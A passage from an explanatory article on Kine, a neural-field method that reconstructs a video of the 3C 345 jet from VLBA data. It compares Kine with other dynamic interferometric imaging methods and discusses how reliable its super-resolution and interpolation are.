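Fitting several dates together can answer a question that no single date can, as a much simplified example shows. In this example, the jet contains only one small spot, which moves along a line, and one pair of antennas observes it. The phase of the visibility is −2πux, where x is the spot's position. If x increases by 1/u, the phase makes one full turn and returns to the same value, so the antennas cannot tell the two positions apart. For the VLBA's longest baseline at 15 gigahertz, 1/u is about 0.5 milliarcseconds.

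Suppose the phases on three equally spaced dates correspond to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0 milliarcseconds. Any multiple of 0.5 may be added to each of these, so the possible positions are:

| Date | Possible positions (milliarcseconds) |
|---|---|
| First | …, −0.4, **0.1**, 0.6, 1.1, 1.6, … |
| Second | …, −0.2, **0.3**, 0.8, 1.3, 1.8, … |
| Third | …, −0.5, 0.0, **0.5**, 1.0, 1.5, … |

An astronomer who assumes that the spot moves at a steady speed, and prefers slow motion, would choose the positions 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Picking the position nearest to zero on each date would instead give 0.1, −0.2 and 0.0, a spot that jumps one way and then back. The preference for slow motion is needed because, if the spot began at 0.1, it could also have moved steadily to 0.8 and then 1.5, or backwards to −0.2 and then −0.5. Those paths cover 0.7 and 0.3 milliarcseconds per interval, compared with 0.2 for the chosen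 path.

This preference can also lead to the wrong answer. If the spot really moves from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.7, the phases correspond to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The slowest path that fits them is 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, and on it the spot moves in the opposite direction. Wagon wheels in old films sometimes seem to turn backwards for the same reason. With one pair of antennas, the slowest path is reliable only if the spot moves less than 0.25 milliarcseconds (half of 0.5) from one date to the next.

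Observing more often would help by making the steps smaller. Adding a second pair of antennas with a different spacing would eliminate most of the false positions, even on a single date. If the second pair's phase repeats every 0.8 milliarcseconds, the positions that fit both pairs are 4 milliarcseconds apart. On the second date of the last example, its phase would fit 0.4 but not −0.1.

The VLBA has up to 45 antenna pairs, so it could easily locate a single spot. But a real jet has many features at once, and very different arrangements of them could fit the data because parts of the Fourier plane are unmeasured. The knots in 3C 345 move about 0.08 milliarcseconds between epochs of average spacing, well within the limit for even the longest baseline, so it is reasonable to prefer slow change when fitting this jet, at least where the epochs aren't unusually far apart.

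A neural field can have this preference without an explicit rule about speed. When a spot 0.2 milliarcseconds wide passes over a fixed point on the sky, the point stays bright for a whole interval if the spot moves 0.2 milliarcseconds per interval, but for less than a third of one if it moves 0.7. Fast motion requires the brightness at each point to change rapidly, and a network with mostly slow waves in its time encoding does not easily produce rapid changes. When a slow path and a fast path match the data equally well, the fit will usually produce the slow one.

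### What is "AI" about it?

The University of Toronto calls Kine "AI-driven", and IAA-CSIC describes it as a deep-learning model. Both descriptions are fair, because Kine uses a neural network with several layers, and the computer adjusts its weights step by step to reduce a loss. Companies train chatbots and video generators the same way. However, a video generator is trained on an enormous collection of existing clips and then produces a plausible new one in response to a written request. Kine's network is trained only on observations of one jet, so it can't copy features from other jets.

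Using Kine resembles fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and a neural field may have hundreds of thousands, but both summarize one set of measurements. The finished weights describe only 3C 345 between 1995 and 2022, so astronomers have to start a new fit to image a different source.

A method like Kine could build in knowledge of other objects, as Wu and colleagues did in 2022. They first fitted a neural field to the visibilities of a single source, but it filled in the gaps poorly when the measurements were as sparse as in VLBI. They then added a second network and trained the two together on simulated observations of galaxies from two collections of about 20,000 pictures each. The combined system could reconstruct a new galaxy in one pass, with no new fit. But such a system may fill gaps with features typical of its training pictures. This would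 be a serious concern for jets, since nobody has a collection of true, perfectly sharp pictures of them to train on.

The difficulties with the first network don't carry over directly to Kine, because Kine's network represents the brightness on the sky, while Wu and colleagues' network represented the visibilities as a function of u and v. On the sky, a tendency towards smoothness favours glowing clouds without abrupt edges, which is plausible for a jet. In the Fourier plane, the same tendency mainly implies that the source is small, which helps much less in working out what it looks like.

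Before the *Nature* paper appeared, Müller, von Fellenberg and colleagues (2026) observed the blazar 3C 279 with the Event Horizon Telescope and used Kine as one of three imaging methods. In *Dynamics and geometry of the inner sub-parsec-scale jet in 3C 279*, they describe it as "unsupervised machine learning avoiding explicit regularizers". Machine learning is supervised if the training data include the correct answers, as when Wu and colleagues gave their system both the simulated measurements and the galaxy that produced them. Kine is unsupervised because it has only the measurements, and during the fit a proposed video is tested only on whether it predicts them.

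A regularizer is an extra term in the loss that penalizes images an astronomer considers unlikely. The computer then minimizes

L(w) + λR(I),

where R measures how undesirable the image or video is, and λ determines how much this counts compared with the fit to the data. To obtain a smooth video, for example, R could be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring frames. DoG-HiT, another of the methods used on 3C 279, favours images that it can build from a small number of simple wave-like patterns. Regularizers make an astronomer's assumptions visible, but someone has to choose them and set λ, and different choices can give different images.

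Kine's loss has no such term, according to Müller and colleagues. The method still makes assumptions, but they are harder to see than a term in a formula. With six scans per session and ten antennas, 116 epochs would yield about 31,000 visibilities once each scan is averaged. A network like that of SaraerToosi and colleagues has many times more weights than this, so countless settings of the weights would fit the data. Which one the computer finds depends on the encoding, the number of layers, the starting weights and when the fit stops. Feng and colleagues call the resulting tendency towards smooth answers implicit regularization.

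Whether implicit regularization is enough depends on the data. SaraerToosi and colleagues warn that plain neural fields easily overfit sparse measurements, matching the noise and producing false structure in the gaps. They tested this on maps of wind speed over North America, with about 500 measurements per frame. A plain network that took time as an input had a typical error of 2.7, while their own method, which also assumes that the changes follow a simple pattern, had an error of 2.3. With ten times as many measurements, the errors fell to 2.3 and 1.5, so the plain network improved less.

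Arratia (2024) reached a similar conclusion about X-ray tomography of moving objects. Neural fields fitted to the data alone did worse than those with an added regularizer for motion. That regularizer used the optical flow equation,

∂I/∂t + v · ∇I = 0,

which states that brightness moves from place to place with velocity v but doesn't increase or fade along the way.

These results suggest that a motion term might improve Kine's video too. But knots in a jet brighten and fade, so the equation would be wrong for 3C 345 in an important respect. The team also uses optical flow afterwards to measure how the jet moves. If the fit had already forced the video to satisfy the same equation, it would be hard to tell how much of the measured motion came from the radio data rather than the equation.

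Space Daily calls Kine a "physics-constrained reconstruction" and attributes the physics to the forward model, which reproduces how an interferometer responds to light from the sky. This physics is well established and applies to any source. The method of Feng and colleagues also includes a theory of how gas moves near a black hole, and it penalizes the fit for departing from that theory. Kine's outline contains no comparable theory of how plasma should flow in a jet, so no such theory required the motion in the video.

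Müller and colleagues also note that newer imaging methods usually need less manual work than CLEAN and depend less on how the user calibrates the data. For example, users don't have to place windows. The team makes the remaining decisions before the fit, choosing the network's size, the encoding and how long the fit runs. These choices are part of the code, so another group can repeat the fit with the same ones, which is difficult with an image that an astronomer cleaned by hand.

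## How does Kine differ from other ways of making video from radio interferometers?

Kine's fit contains no rule about how a jet moves. The network tends to make brightness change smoothly, and everything else about the motion has to come from the radio data. Other methods of making video from interferometer data use more definite assumptions about how the source changes. A good assumption can bring out motion that is barely visible in the data, but a wrong one can hide real motion or create false motion.

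Most of these methods are meant for the Event Horizon Telescope, particularly for its observations of Sagittarius A* (Sgr A*), the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Gas close to it can complete an orbit in 4 to 30 minutes, depending on the black hole's spin. Astronomers therefore can't combine a whole night's measurements into one image, as they can for a distant jet. Bouman and colleagues had 21 measurements for one frame of a simulated Sgr A* video, compared with 1,736 for one frame of a jet that the VLBA observed. With fewer measurements per frame, the video depends more on the method's assumption about how the source changes.

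The table compares six methods. M87* is the black hole in the nearby galaxy M87.

| Method | Assumption about change | Tests on black holes and jets | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarWarps | Each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before | Simulated Sgr A*, real M87 jet | Approximate, for each frame |
| resolve | Brightness varies smoothly, to a degree learned from the data | Simulations, real M87* | Yes, as a set of sample videos |
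| Optimal transport | Brightness travels no further than necessary | Simulated Sgr A* | No |
| BH-NeRF | Gas follows Keplerian orbits, and no new flares appear | Simulated Sgr A* | No |
| PI-DEF | Gas roughly follows a velocity model that the fit can correct | Simulated Sgr A* | No |
| NeuralDMD | A limited number of patterns oscillate or fade | Simulated Sgr A* | No |

### StarWarps: each frame resembles the last

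StarWarps, which Bouman and colleagues introduced in 2017, represents a video as a series of ordinary images made of pixels. If xₜ is the list of pixel values at step t, the method assumes that

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + deviation.

The matrix A moves brightness around the image in the same way at every step. In the published tests, it had at most four adjustable numbers, enough to describe rotation, stretching and shearing. The deviations are random and follow a Gaussian distribution, and the user sets their typical size with a quantity called Q. This is called a Gaussian Markov model because each frame depends directly only on its neighbours.

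The computer goes through the observations twice. The forward pass predicts each frame from earlier data, and the backward pass estimates it from the data at that moment and later. The computer then averages the two results, giving more weight to the more certain one. Suppose the forward pass gives a pixel a brightness of 10 ± 1 and the backward pass gives 16 ± 2. The weights are inversely proportional to the squared uncertainties, so the average is

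(4/5) × 10 + (1/5) × 16 = 11.2,

with an uncertainty of about 0.9. The real calculation also records how the errors in different pixels are related. When Bouman and colleagues switched off this exchange of uncertainties in a simulation, the ring around the black hole came out much worse.

Keeping track of the uncertainties takes a lot of memory. A 70-by-70-pixel image has 4,900 values, but the table describing how their errors are related has about 24 million entries. The uncertainties are also only approximate when the data include closure phases, because the method has to approximate a nonlinear relationship between image and data as linear.

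Bouman and colleagues tried StarWarps on a real jet, using ten VLBA observations of M87 made at 43 gigahertz between January and August 2007. They set A to leave the image unchanged, so any motion had to come from the deviations. The video showed a forked jet with a brighter region travelling outwards along its arms. A smaller Q made neighbouring frames more alike and suppressed some of this motion.

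The M87 test is the closest precedent for the video of 3C 345, because it also fitted several VLBA epochs of a jet together. But its images had a lower dynamic range than those from other methods, and another video method from the same year gave a cleaner result. StarWarps did better than that method when measurements were very scarce, which is rarely the main difficulty with the VLBA.

StarWarps can also estimate A from the data. It alternates between finding the best frames for the current A and the best A for those frames. This worked well for a simulated image that rotated as a whole. It also found the right direction of rotation for a bright spot circling a steady disk, even though no single A can describe that motion. The knots in 3C 345 leave the core in different directions and at different times, so one fixed pattern of motion would probably describe this jet poorly.

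### resolve: learning how smooth the source is

With StarWarps, the user decides how much one frame may differ from the next, while the resolve method estimates this from the observations. In "M87* in space, time, and frequency", Arras, Frank and colleagues (2021) model the logarithm of the brightness as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at nearby places and times tend to be similar. The fit determines both the brightness and how quickly this similarity fades with distance and time. Using the logarithm ensures that the brightness is never negative.

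Like Kine, resolve favours smooth change without prescribing a direction or speed. But with Kine's positional encoding, someone has to choose before the fit how fast the video can easily change, whereas in resolve the data help determine this.

The other important difference is that resolve produces a set of videos that are all compatible with the data. A feature that is bright in every video is fairly secure, but we can't tell from the data whether a feature that appears in only some of them is real. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation searches only near one solution, so it can miss a very different video that fits the data equally well.

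Arras and colleagues applied the method to Event Horizon Telescope observations of M87* from four days within a week in 2017. Parts of the ring changed in brightness by up to 6 per cent a day, and the ring's brightest side shifted, in agreement with the telescope team's analysis. The ring's diameter was 45 ± 3 microarcseconds, compared with the team's 42 ± 3. The video also contained two faint structures outside the ring. Nothing similar appeared in the six simulated tests, but Arras and colleagues couldn't rule out that some unmodelled effect in the measurements had caused the structures.

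The uncertainties were useful when comparing two nearby radio frequencies. The southern part of the ring seemed to have a different spectrum from the rest. The group didn't report this as a discovery because the uncertainty map showed that the difference wasn't significant, and similar false features appeared in the simulations.

### Optimal transport: moving brightness as little as possible

A regularizer that penalizes pixel-by-pixel differences between neighbouring frames works badly for a small moving spot. Once the spot moves further than its own width between frames, its old and new positions no longer overlap, and the penalty is the same however far it moved.

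Nilipour, Moriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal transport regularized dynamic radio interferometric reconstruction*, penalize the effort of moving the brightness instead. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move earth from one place to another with the least work. For two frames I and J, the cost is

W(I, J) = min Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

Here Pᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i in the first frame to pixel j in the second, and Cᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the two pixels. The computer searches for the set of moves that turns the first frame into the second with the smallest sum of Pᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ. In practice it uses a faster approximation, the Sinkhorn distance.

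Suppose a spot moves four pixels between the first and third frames, its two positions don't overlap, and there are no data for the second frame. The pixel-by-pixel penalty, if it uses squared differences, is smallest when the second frame contains two spots of half the brightness, one at each position, so the spot fades out in one place while it fades in at the other. The optimal transport penalty is smallest when the second frame contains a single spot halfway between them. Two moves of two pixels give a penalty of 2² + 2² = 8, whereas the version with two half-bright spots gives 16.

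Kine's smoothness is closer to the pixel-by-pixel kind, because a neural field that takes time as an input varies smoothly at each point of the sky. This probably matters little for 3C 345. Between epochs of average spacing, a knot moves less than the width of the finest detail, which IAA-CSIC reports as roughly 0.12 milliarcseconds. The old and new positions overlap, and the average of two overlapping spots looks much like one spot in the middle. The difference could become visible over a long gap between epochs.

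To test their penalty, Nilipour and colleagues simulated about three hours of Event Horizon Telescope observations of a ring with a bright spot orbiting it every 80 minutes. The data included realistic noise and antenna errors. They first made the best video they could with the usual penalties, then used it as the starting point for a fit with optimal transport:

| | True video | Usual penalties | Optimal transport |
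|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness of the spot (janskys) | 0.097 | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| Average error in the spot's angle | – | 21.1° | 6.3° |

The improvement is large, but the test suited the method because the simulated spot moved steadily and kept its brightness. In a second simulation with turbulent gas, optimal transport followed the brightest region well but displaced or blurred some smaller details. Giving the penalty too much weight also suppresses the motion altogether. Nilipour and colleagues chose the weight by comparing their videos with the true one, which is possible only in a simulation. They expect the same value to work for real data of similar quality.

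The current version gives every frame the same total brightness, so the brightness of any new feature has to come from elsewhere in the image. That is a reasonable approximation if the total changes little from frame to frame, but the knots in a jet brighten and fade over the years. Mathematicians have developed "unbalanced" versions of optimal transport that allow brightness to appear and disappear.

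### BH-NeRF and PI-DEF: using the physics of orbits

Levis and Bouman have also worked on neural fields that reconstruct the gas around a black hole in three dimensions. This is much harder than making a flat video because telescopes see the gas from only one direction. The first of these methods, BH-NeRF (2022), makes up for the missing views by assuming that the gas moves on Keplerian orbits, in which material closer to the centre goes round faster. Levis, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Gravitationally Lensed Black Hole Emission Tomography*, use the rule

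ω(r) ∝ r^(−3/2),

where ω is the orbital frequency at distance r. Gas twice as far out takes about 2.8 times as long to complete an orbit.

The network takes only a position and returns the emission there at the start of the observation. For a later moment, the computer rotates the gas at each distance from the black hole by the angle it has orbited since the start. It then follows the light to the telescope along paths bent by the black hole's gravity. As the gas orbits, the telescope sees it from different sides, which supplies some of the information that a medical scanner gets by moving around a patient. The fit can also estimate the axis of the orbits. Levis and colleagues found that it could settle on exactly the opposite axis, so they start it from both directions and keep the better result.

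The assumption helps a lot when it is correct. In simulations where the gas followed Keplerian orbits, BH-NeRF recovered up to eight bright spots far better than a network that took time as an input and had no built-in model of orbits. But BH-NeRF needs the black hole's mass and spin in advance, and it can't represent a flare that begins after the observation starts. Feng and colleagues report that a related technique produced the first three-dimensional reconstruction of a real flare near Sgr A*. They attribute its success to two conditions: the flare was far enough from the black hole for Keplerian motion to describe it well, and apparently no new flares began during the observation.

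Closer in, gas spirals inwards and turbulence disturbs its motion. For this region, Feng and colleagues developed PI-DEF, which fits two networks together. One gives the emission at any position and time, and the other gives the velocity of the gas at any position. The computer repeatedly does the following:

1. It predicts the telescope's measurements from the emission and compares them with the data.
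2. It moves the emission forward by a short interval according to the velocity network, then checks whether the emission network gives the same result for the later time.
3. It compares the velocities with a theoretical model, and penalizes differences.

The third penalty is strong at the start of the fit and almost disappears by the end. The theory therefore influences the early stages, but the fit can later depart from it to match the data.

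Feng and colleagues tested PI-DEF on five simulated patterns of gas and deliberately gave it a wrong velocity model. They simulated observations from a planned expansion of the Event Horizon Telescope to 23 telescopes. PI-DEF had an average squared error of 0.000023, compared with 0.000038 for a network without a motion constraint and 0.000049 for BH-NeRF. They gave the network without the constraint one advantage, the correct effect of velocity on the gas's brightness.

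In the two sets of simulations, BH-NeRF, which assumes Keplerian orbits, clearly outperformed the unconstrained network when the gas followed such orbits but did worse when it didn't. Astronomers have no equally simple law for the motion of bright patches in a jet, so it was sensible to leave that motion unconstrained in Kine, provided the data were good enough.

PI-DEF can also measure velocity directly, whereas the Kine team computes motion from the finished video. But PI-DEF's velocities are reliable only where there is plenty of glowing gas, because in darker regions almost any velocity would fit the data.

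### NeuralDMD: building a video from a few patterns

NeuralDMD combines neural fields with dynamic mode decomposition, an older technique for describing a complicated flow as a sum of simple patterns, called modes. The video has the form

I(x, y, t) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x, y) bⱼ e^(Ωⱼt).

The network supplies the modes wⱼ, each a fixed image, and bⱼ sets a mode's initial strength. The complex number Ωⱼ = αⱼ + iωⱼ determines how the mode changes. Its imaginary part, ωⱼ, makes the mode oscillate, and its real part, αⱼ, makes it grow or fade. SaraerToosi and colleagues allow only zero or negative αⱼ, so no individual mode can grow. Otherwise the brightness could increase without limit when they extended the video beyond the last observation.

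A test with a single spot orbiting a black hole shows how fixed images, or modes, can combine to produce movement. The first mode didn't change and showed a ring, the spot's average over time. The second oscillated at exactly the spot's orbital frequency, and the rest at multiples of it. Added together, the modes were bright at the spot's current position and cancelled out elsewhere.

NeuralDMD's modes describe anything that repeats efficiently, but a knot in a jet leaves the core once, travels outwards and fades, so NeuralDMD would probably need many modes to follow it. SaraerToosi and colleagues found a similar limit with simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder. In the more turbulent of two cases, a plain neural field could reproduce the observed period more accurately than NeuralDMD, although its forecasts were less reliable.

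### Does a plain neural field invent motion?

The most relevant comparison for Kine is between NeuralDMD and a plain neural field, which has the same basic design as Kine. SaraerToosi and colleagues simulated gas around Sgr A* and calculated what the eight telescopes of the 2017 Event Horizon Telescope would have measured. They fitted both methods to the first 1.6 hours of data and ran each fit five times from different starting weights. L is the number of wave pairs in the positional encoding, and the errors are on a scale where the peak brightness is 1:

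| Method | L | Typical error | Structural similarity (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralDMD | 2 | 0.035 ± 0.010 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |
| NeuralDMD | 10 | 0.066 ± 0.003 | 0.54 ± 0.002 |
| Plain neural field | 3 | 0.051 ± 0.003 | 0.81 ± 0.01 |
| Plain neural field | 10 | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |

The ranges show how much the results varied between the five runs, not the uncertainty in any one video. NeuralDMD had the smallest error, but the plain network with L = 3 scored higher on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark. With L = 10, the plain network's error more than tripled and depended heavily on the starting weights. So a plain network can do well on very sparse data, but only with suitable settings.

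In representative fits, χ² was 0.92 for the plain network and 1.09 for NeuralDMD. Both are close to the ideal value of 1, so agreement with the measurements couldn't show which video was better. When the two methods continued the video for another 1.4 hours without data, the plain network quickly went wrong and NeuralDMD remained stable. This is a reason not to extend a plain network's video beyond its last observation, but it is weak evidence about the frames within the observed period.

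In a more worrying supplementary test, SaraerToosi and colleagues simulated an expanded array of 15 stations and used optical flow to compute the average motion in each video. The plain network overfitted the sparse, noisy data and showed motion that wasn't in the true video. StarWarps avoided false motion but missed much of the real motion, and NeuralDMD came closest to the truth. With 23 stations, the plain network scored almost as well as NeuralDMD on the direction of motion, but it still showed false motion, which the score didn't reflect.

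SaraerToosi and colleagues didn't test Kine, so they haven't shown that it fails in this way. They used simulated Event Horizon Telescope observations, which usually provide far fewer measurements than the VLBA's before the source changes. Eight telescopes form at most 28 pairs, whereas a MOJAVE epoch with ten antennas and six scans supplies about 270 averaged visibilities, which can be combined because the jet hardly changes between scans. The larger simulated arrays come closer to this number, with up to 105 pairs for 15 stations and 253 for 23, so the number of measurements can't be the only thing that matters.

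The jet of 3C 345 also changes much more slowly than the gas near Sgr A*, which changes shape within minutes. The jet looks nearly the same from one epoch to the next, so if Kine's network produced a false movement between two closely spaced epochs, that movement would usually conflict with the data from one of them. Other researchers could check this by running Kine's published code on the simulations that misled the plain network.

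## How much of the video is measured, and how much is inferred?

The 116 epochs cover just over one per cent of the days between 1995 and 2022. There are no measurements for the other days, and even on observing dates the VLBA sampled only part of the Fourier plane. Space Daily describes the frames between observing dates as "modelled estimates", but the frames on observing dates are also partly estimates, especially in details finer than the beam.

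### Frames on observing dates

For dates with observations, the fit compares the video frame directly with the data. Bright structure affects nearly all of the roughly 270 averaged visibilities from each date. For example, moving a knot by a quarter of the beam in the direction of the longest baseline would shift the phase of its contribution on that baseline by 90 degrees. The data therefore tightly constrain where the network can place a bright knot.

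The data constrain other parts of the frame less tightly. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels contains 40,000 brightness values, while 270 visibilities supply only 540 numbers, an amplitude and a phase each. The remaining information has to come from other epochs and from the network's tendency towards smooth images. A faint patch between two knots may depend more on observations from the surrounding years than on those from the date of the frame.

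Each epoch of 3C 345 observations contains enough data for its own image, so astronomers can check the bright structure in Kine's video. They can blur a Kine frame to the resolution of the CLEAN image from the same date and compare the two.

### How much sharper and deeper the images are

Foschi says in IAA-CSIC's statement that Kine improves resolution about four times and dynamic range more than 100 times. Space Daily reports that the effective resolution in validation tests averaged about 113 microarcseconds, 4.2 times finer than the nominal beam of 475. At the distance of 3C 345, this is about 2.5 light-years across the sky instead of 10. Space Daily also reports a total dynamic range of about 500,000, some 140 times the CLEAN result, which implies roughly 3,600 for CLEAN.

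According to Space Daily, much of the gain in resolution already appeared when the team ran Kine on individual epochs, while combining all 116 epochs contributed strongly to the dynamic range. Live Science writes that the video's resolution is four times higher than any individual image's. This comparison is fair for conventional images, but Kine's single-epoch images were already much sharper than those.

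Averaging can explain only part of the gain in dynamic range. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of observations, so combining 116 equally good epochs of an unchanging source would reduce it by a factor of √116, or about 11. Some of the remaining factor of 13 probably comes from better removal of sidelobes, which fall in different places at each epoch and so are easier to distinguish from the jet in a joint fit.

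The figure of 500,000 could also depend partly on how the team defined noise, which Space Daily doesn't specify. Astronomers often measure noise in the empty parts of an image, and a smooth network can make those parts almost perfectly dark. This gives a very high dynamic range even if the network has also smoothed away something real. The figure therefore doesn't guarantee that the video shows every feature down to that level, or that all the features that faint are real.

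The gains are also specific to these observations. Foschi and colleagues say the gains depend on the amount and quality of the data and on how often the array observed.

### How an image can be finer than the beam

CLEAN blurs its list of points to the width of the beam in its last step, but the visibilities also contain information about smaller structure. Suppose a source consists of two points, each of brightness S, separated by a distance d in the direction of a baseline. The amplitude of the visibility is then

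|V| = 2S |cos(πud)|,

where u is the length of the baseline in wavelengths. If the two points were in the same place, the amplitude would be 2S. For the VLBA's longest baseline at 15 gigahertz, 1/u is about 475 microarcseconds, which gives the following results:

| Separation (microarcseconds) | Amplitude compared with a single point |
|---|---|
| 238 | 0% |
| 113 | 73% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 25 | 99% |

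When two points are 113 microarcseconds apart, more than a quarter of the signal disappears. An array that measures amplitudes to within 5 per cent would easily detect this loss, even though the points are much closer together than the width of the beam. At 25 microarcseconds, the same array couldn't distinguish the pair from a single point.

However, different shapes can cause the same drop in amplitude. A single oval blob about 140 microarcseconds long, measured at half its peak brightness, would also reduce the amplitude on the longest baseline to 73 per cent. On a baseline half as long, the two points would give 93.1 per cent and the blob 92.5 per cent, a difference too small to measure reliably. The data can therefore show roughly how wide a feature is, but its exact shape in the image at this scale depends on the assumptions of the imaging method.

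Super-resolution, the recovery of detail finer than the beam, fails when the signal on the longest baselines is weak or badly calibrated. For instance, if the Mauna Kea antenna recorded amplitudes 10 per cent too low, a point source would appear about 80 microarcseconds wide when measured on the longest baseline alone. Self-calibration removes most such errors, but it can also introduce them if the model is wrong. Faint emission is harder to resolve than the bright core because its fine structure may change the visibilities by less than the noise. The figure of 113 microarcseconds is an average, so the resolution is probably worse in the faint outer jet.

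Super-resolution is possible without a neural network. In *Evolution, speed, and precession of the parsec-scale jet in the 3C 84*, Foschi, Gómez and colleagues applied eht-imaging, an earlier program that also relies on a forward model, to 121 observations of the galaxy 3C 84 at 43 gigahertz. They reached a resolution of 80 microarcseconds, two to three times finer than CLEAN's. This fits with Space Daily's report that Kine sharpens even a single epoch.

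An array whose baselines are longer relative to the wavelength can test whether super-resolved detail is real. Müller and colleagues used Kine on VLBA observations of another blazar, 3C 279, at 43 gigahertz, and found that its core was stretched from north to south for several months. The Event Horizon Telescope, which resolves detail of about 20 microarcseconds, showed a similar north–south structure in April 2021. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because CLEAN could also fit the Event Horizon Telescope data without the northernmost feature.

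### Frames between observing dates

For a date without an observation, the network calculates the frame using weights fitted to other dates, and the result can't be checked directly. The possible error depends mainly on how far away those dates are.

The observations are about 2.8 months apart on average. If they were evenly spaced, every frame would be within 1.4 months of an observation. A knot would move less than 0.05 milliarcseconds in that time, which is under half the effective resolution, so even a poor estimate of its path would make little visible difference.

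The observations are irregularly spaced. To measure motion, the team sampled the video at regular times, and the frame furthest from any observation was 5.7 months away, according to Space Daily. The observations on either side of that frame were each at least 5.7 months away, so the gap between them must have been at least 11.4 months. In that time, a knot in 3C 345 moves 0.3 to 0.4 milliarcseconds, around three times the effective resolution. Its old and new positions might not overlap, so the network could show the knot fading out in one place and fading in at another instead of moving.

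The team investigated this with synthetic data, meaning simulated observations of a source whose true appearance they know. A test of this kind usually works as follows:

1. Create a video of an artificial source.
2. Calculate what the telescopes would have measured on each observing date, including the noise.
3. Give only these measurements to the imaging method.
4. Compare its video with the original.

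Bouman and Levis had experience with such tests from the Event Horizon Telescope's images of M87*. For the image based on 2018 observations, the researchers used simulated pictures of simple geometric shapes and explored hundreds of thousands of parameters, according to Caltech's *New Data, Same Great Appearance for M87*. Since these shapes don't all look like a black hole, a method that turned every one of them into a ring would clearly be imposing its users' expectations. Bouman describes the danger as ending up with "an image that we expect rather than one that captures reality".

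The team tested Kine on synthetic data designed to resemble 3C 345. The tests covered the jet's structure, its motion and the frames between epochs, according to Ned Oliveira's *Inteligência artificial transforma 27 anos de observações em vídeo de jato* (2026). Space Daily reports that interpolation preserved the motion reliably up to about six months from the nearest observation. The most distant frame in the analysis of 3C 345 is only just within this limit, at 5.7 months, but most frames are much closer to an observation.

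Neither report describes the artificial jets in detail, such as how fast their knots moved or whether they brightened suddenly. The six-month limit probably depends on these properties. A knot moving twice as fast would cover the same distance in three months, so the reliable period would be shorter.

The video may show the wrong brightness between observations even if it shows the motion correctly. If the core flared for four months in the middle of an 11-month gap and then returned to its previous level, no VLBA measurement in the series would contain any trace of the flare, so no imaging method could recover it. The video is much less likely to miss a new knot entirely, because a knot remains visible as it travels along the jet, but the date it emerged would be less certain.

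### Did the AI invent the film?

People familiar with AI video generators may suspect that Kine made up much of the film, and they have some reason to, because many different videos fit the same measurements. When Müller and colleagues used CLEAN to check their images of 3C 279, different calibration strategies led to two different images that fitted the data about equally well, and only one agreed with the other methods. Neural fields can also go wrong. In simulations by SaraerToosi and colleagues, a plain network overfitted sparse data and produced false motion.

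The smoothness of Kine's video also makes mistakes harder to notice. When a sequence of CLEAN images flickers, viewers can see that something is unreliable, but Kine's video runs as smoothly through an 11-month gap in the observations as through a period with frequent ones. If the network gave a knot the wrong path across the gap, the motion would still look natural.

Kine's network had no footage of other jets to copy, and its video had to fit observations from 116 dates, which rules out most of the videos that a video generator might produce. Oliveira cites the synthetic tests as evidence that the AI didn't simply invent the frames between observations. These tests are good evidence for jets that behave like the artificial ones, but weaker evidence if the real jet did something the team didn't simulate.

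Other researchers can also check the result. Space Daily reports that the team has released code, observations and supporting products on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Oliveira writes that only part of the data is available. This should be a minor obstacle, since MOJAVE publishes its calibrated visibilities separately. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the fit with different starting weights or a different network. Features that appear in every version would be more trustworthy, although networks of similar design may share the same mistakes.

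Some imaging methods, such as resolve, are designed to produce a range of possible images. *Flow-based neural networks for scalable high resolution imaging of VLBI observations* (2026) explains that such a sample carries the measurement errors through to the result. A single video can't do this, and Kine's images of 3C 279 also had no uncertainty estimates.

A single frame from the video is therefore weak evidence for subtle details. It doesn't show whether the VLBA observed on that date. A faint patch in a frame from 2003 may come mostly from data taken in 2002 and 2004, so the frame alone can't prove that the patch was glowing then. It also can't show whether a bright spot smaller than the beam is one object or two. The video is much stronger evidence for changes over several years. In five years, a knot that moves 0.3 milliarcseconds a year travels 1.5 milliarcseconds, more than three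 times the nominal beam, and about 21 epochs of observations cover that motion.

### Predicting observations left out of the fit

The interpolation tests that Space Daily and Oliveira describe used artificial jets. A stronger check would be to leave out some epochs of the real jet's observations, fit Kine to the rest and predict the visibilities on the missing dates. Because the network wouldn't be fitted to the missing data, it couldn't match them by overfitting. If the predictions differed from the measurements by about as much as the noise, that would be direct evidence that Kine's interpolation works for 3C 345.

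Kine should also predict the missing data better than a simple alternative, such as reusing the frame from the nearest observing date. Otherwise, a good score might only mean that the jet had hardly changed. The researchers would also need to allow for antenna errors on the missing dates, for example by comparing closure phases.

Leaving out one epoch at a time would be too easy a test, because with average spacing the missing date would be only 2.8 months from the nearest remaining observation. Leaving out three in a row would create a gap of about 11.3 months, similar to the one around the most distant frame in the team's analysis.

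Researchers could test the super-resolution in the same way. They could leave out the Mauna Kea antenna, which provides the VLBA's longest baselines, fit Kine to the data from the other nine antennas, and predict the amplitudes on the missing baselines. Fine structure affects data from the longest baselines most, so false detail in the video would probably make those predictions wrong.

Röder and colleagues' observations of 3C 345 at 43 gigahertz offer another check, since the team didn't use them in the fit. Any made during gaps in the MOJAVE series would show where the knots were at the time. The comparison would have to allow for the core's different position at 43 gigahertz and for knots that look different at the two frequencies.

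## How fast does the jet move, and how can it seem faster than light?

According to Space Daily, the bright knots in the video of 3C 345 seem to move at 10 to 13 times the speed of light, and the plasma around them at 9 to 12 times. Nothing in the jet really travels that fast. These are apparent speeds, which are the distance a feature moves across the sky divided by the time it seems to take. When a jet points almost straight at us, the movement seems to take much less time than it really does.

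### How plasma can seem to outrun light

Suppose a knot moves at 99.65 per cent of the speed of light, at an angle of 5 degrees to our line of sight. It sends out one radio signal now and another in ten years.

1. In those ten years, the knot travels 9.97 light-years. This brings it 9.93 light-years closer to us and moves it 0.87 light-years sideways.
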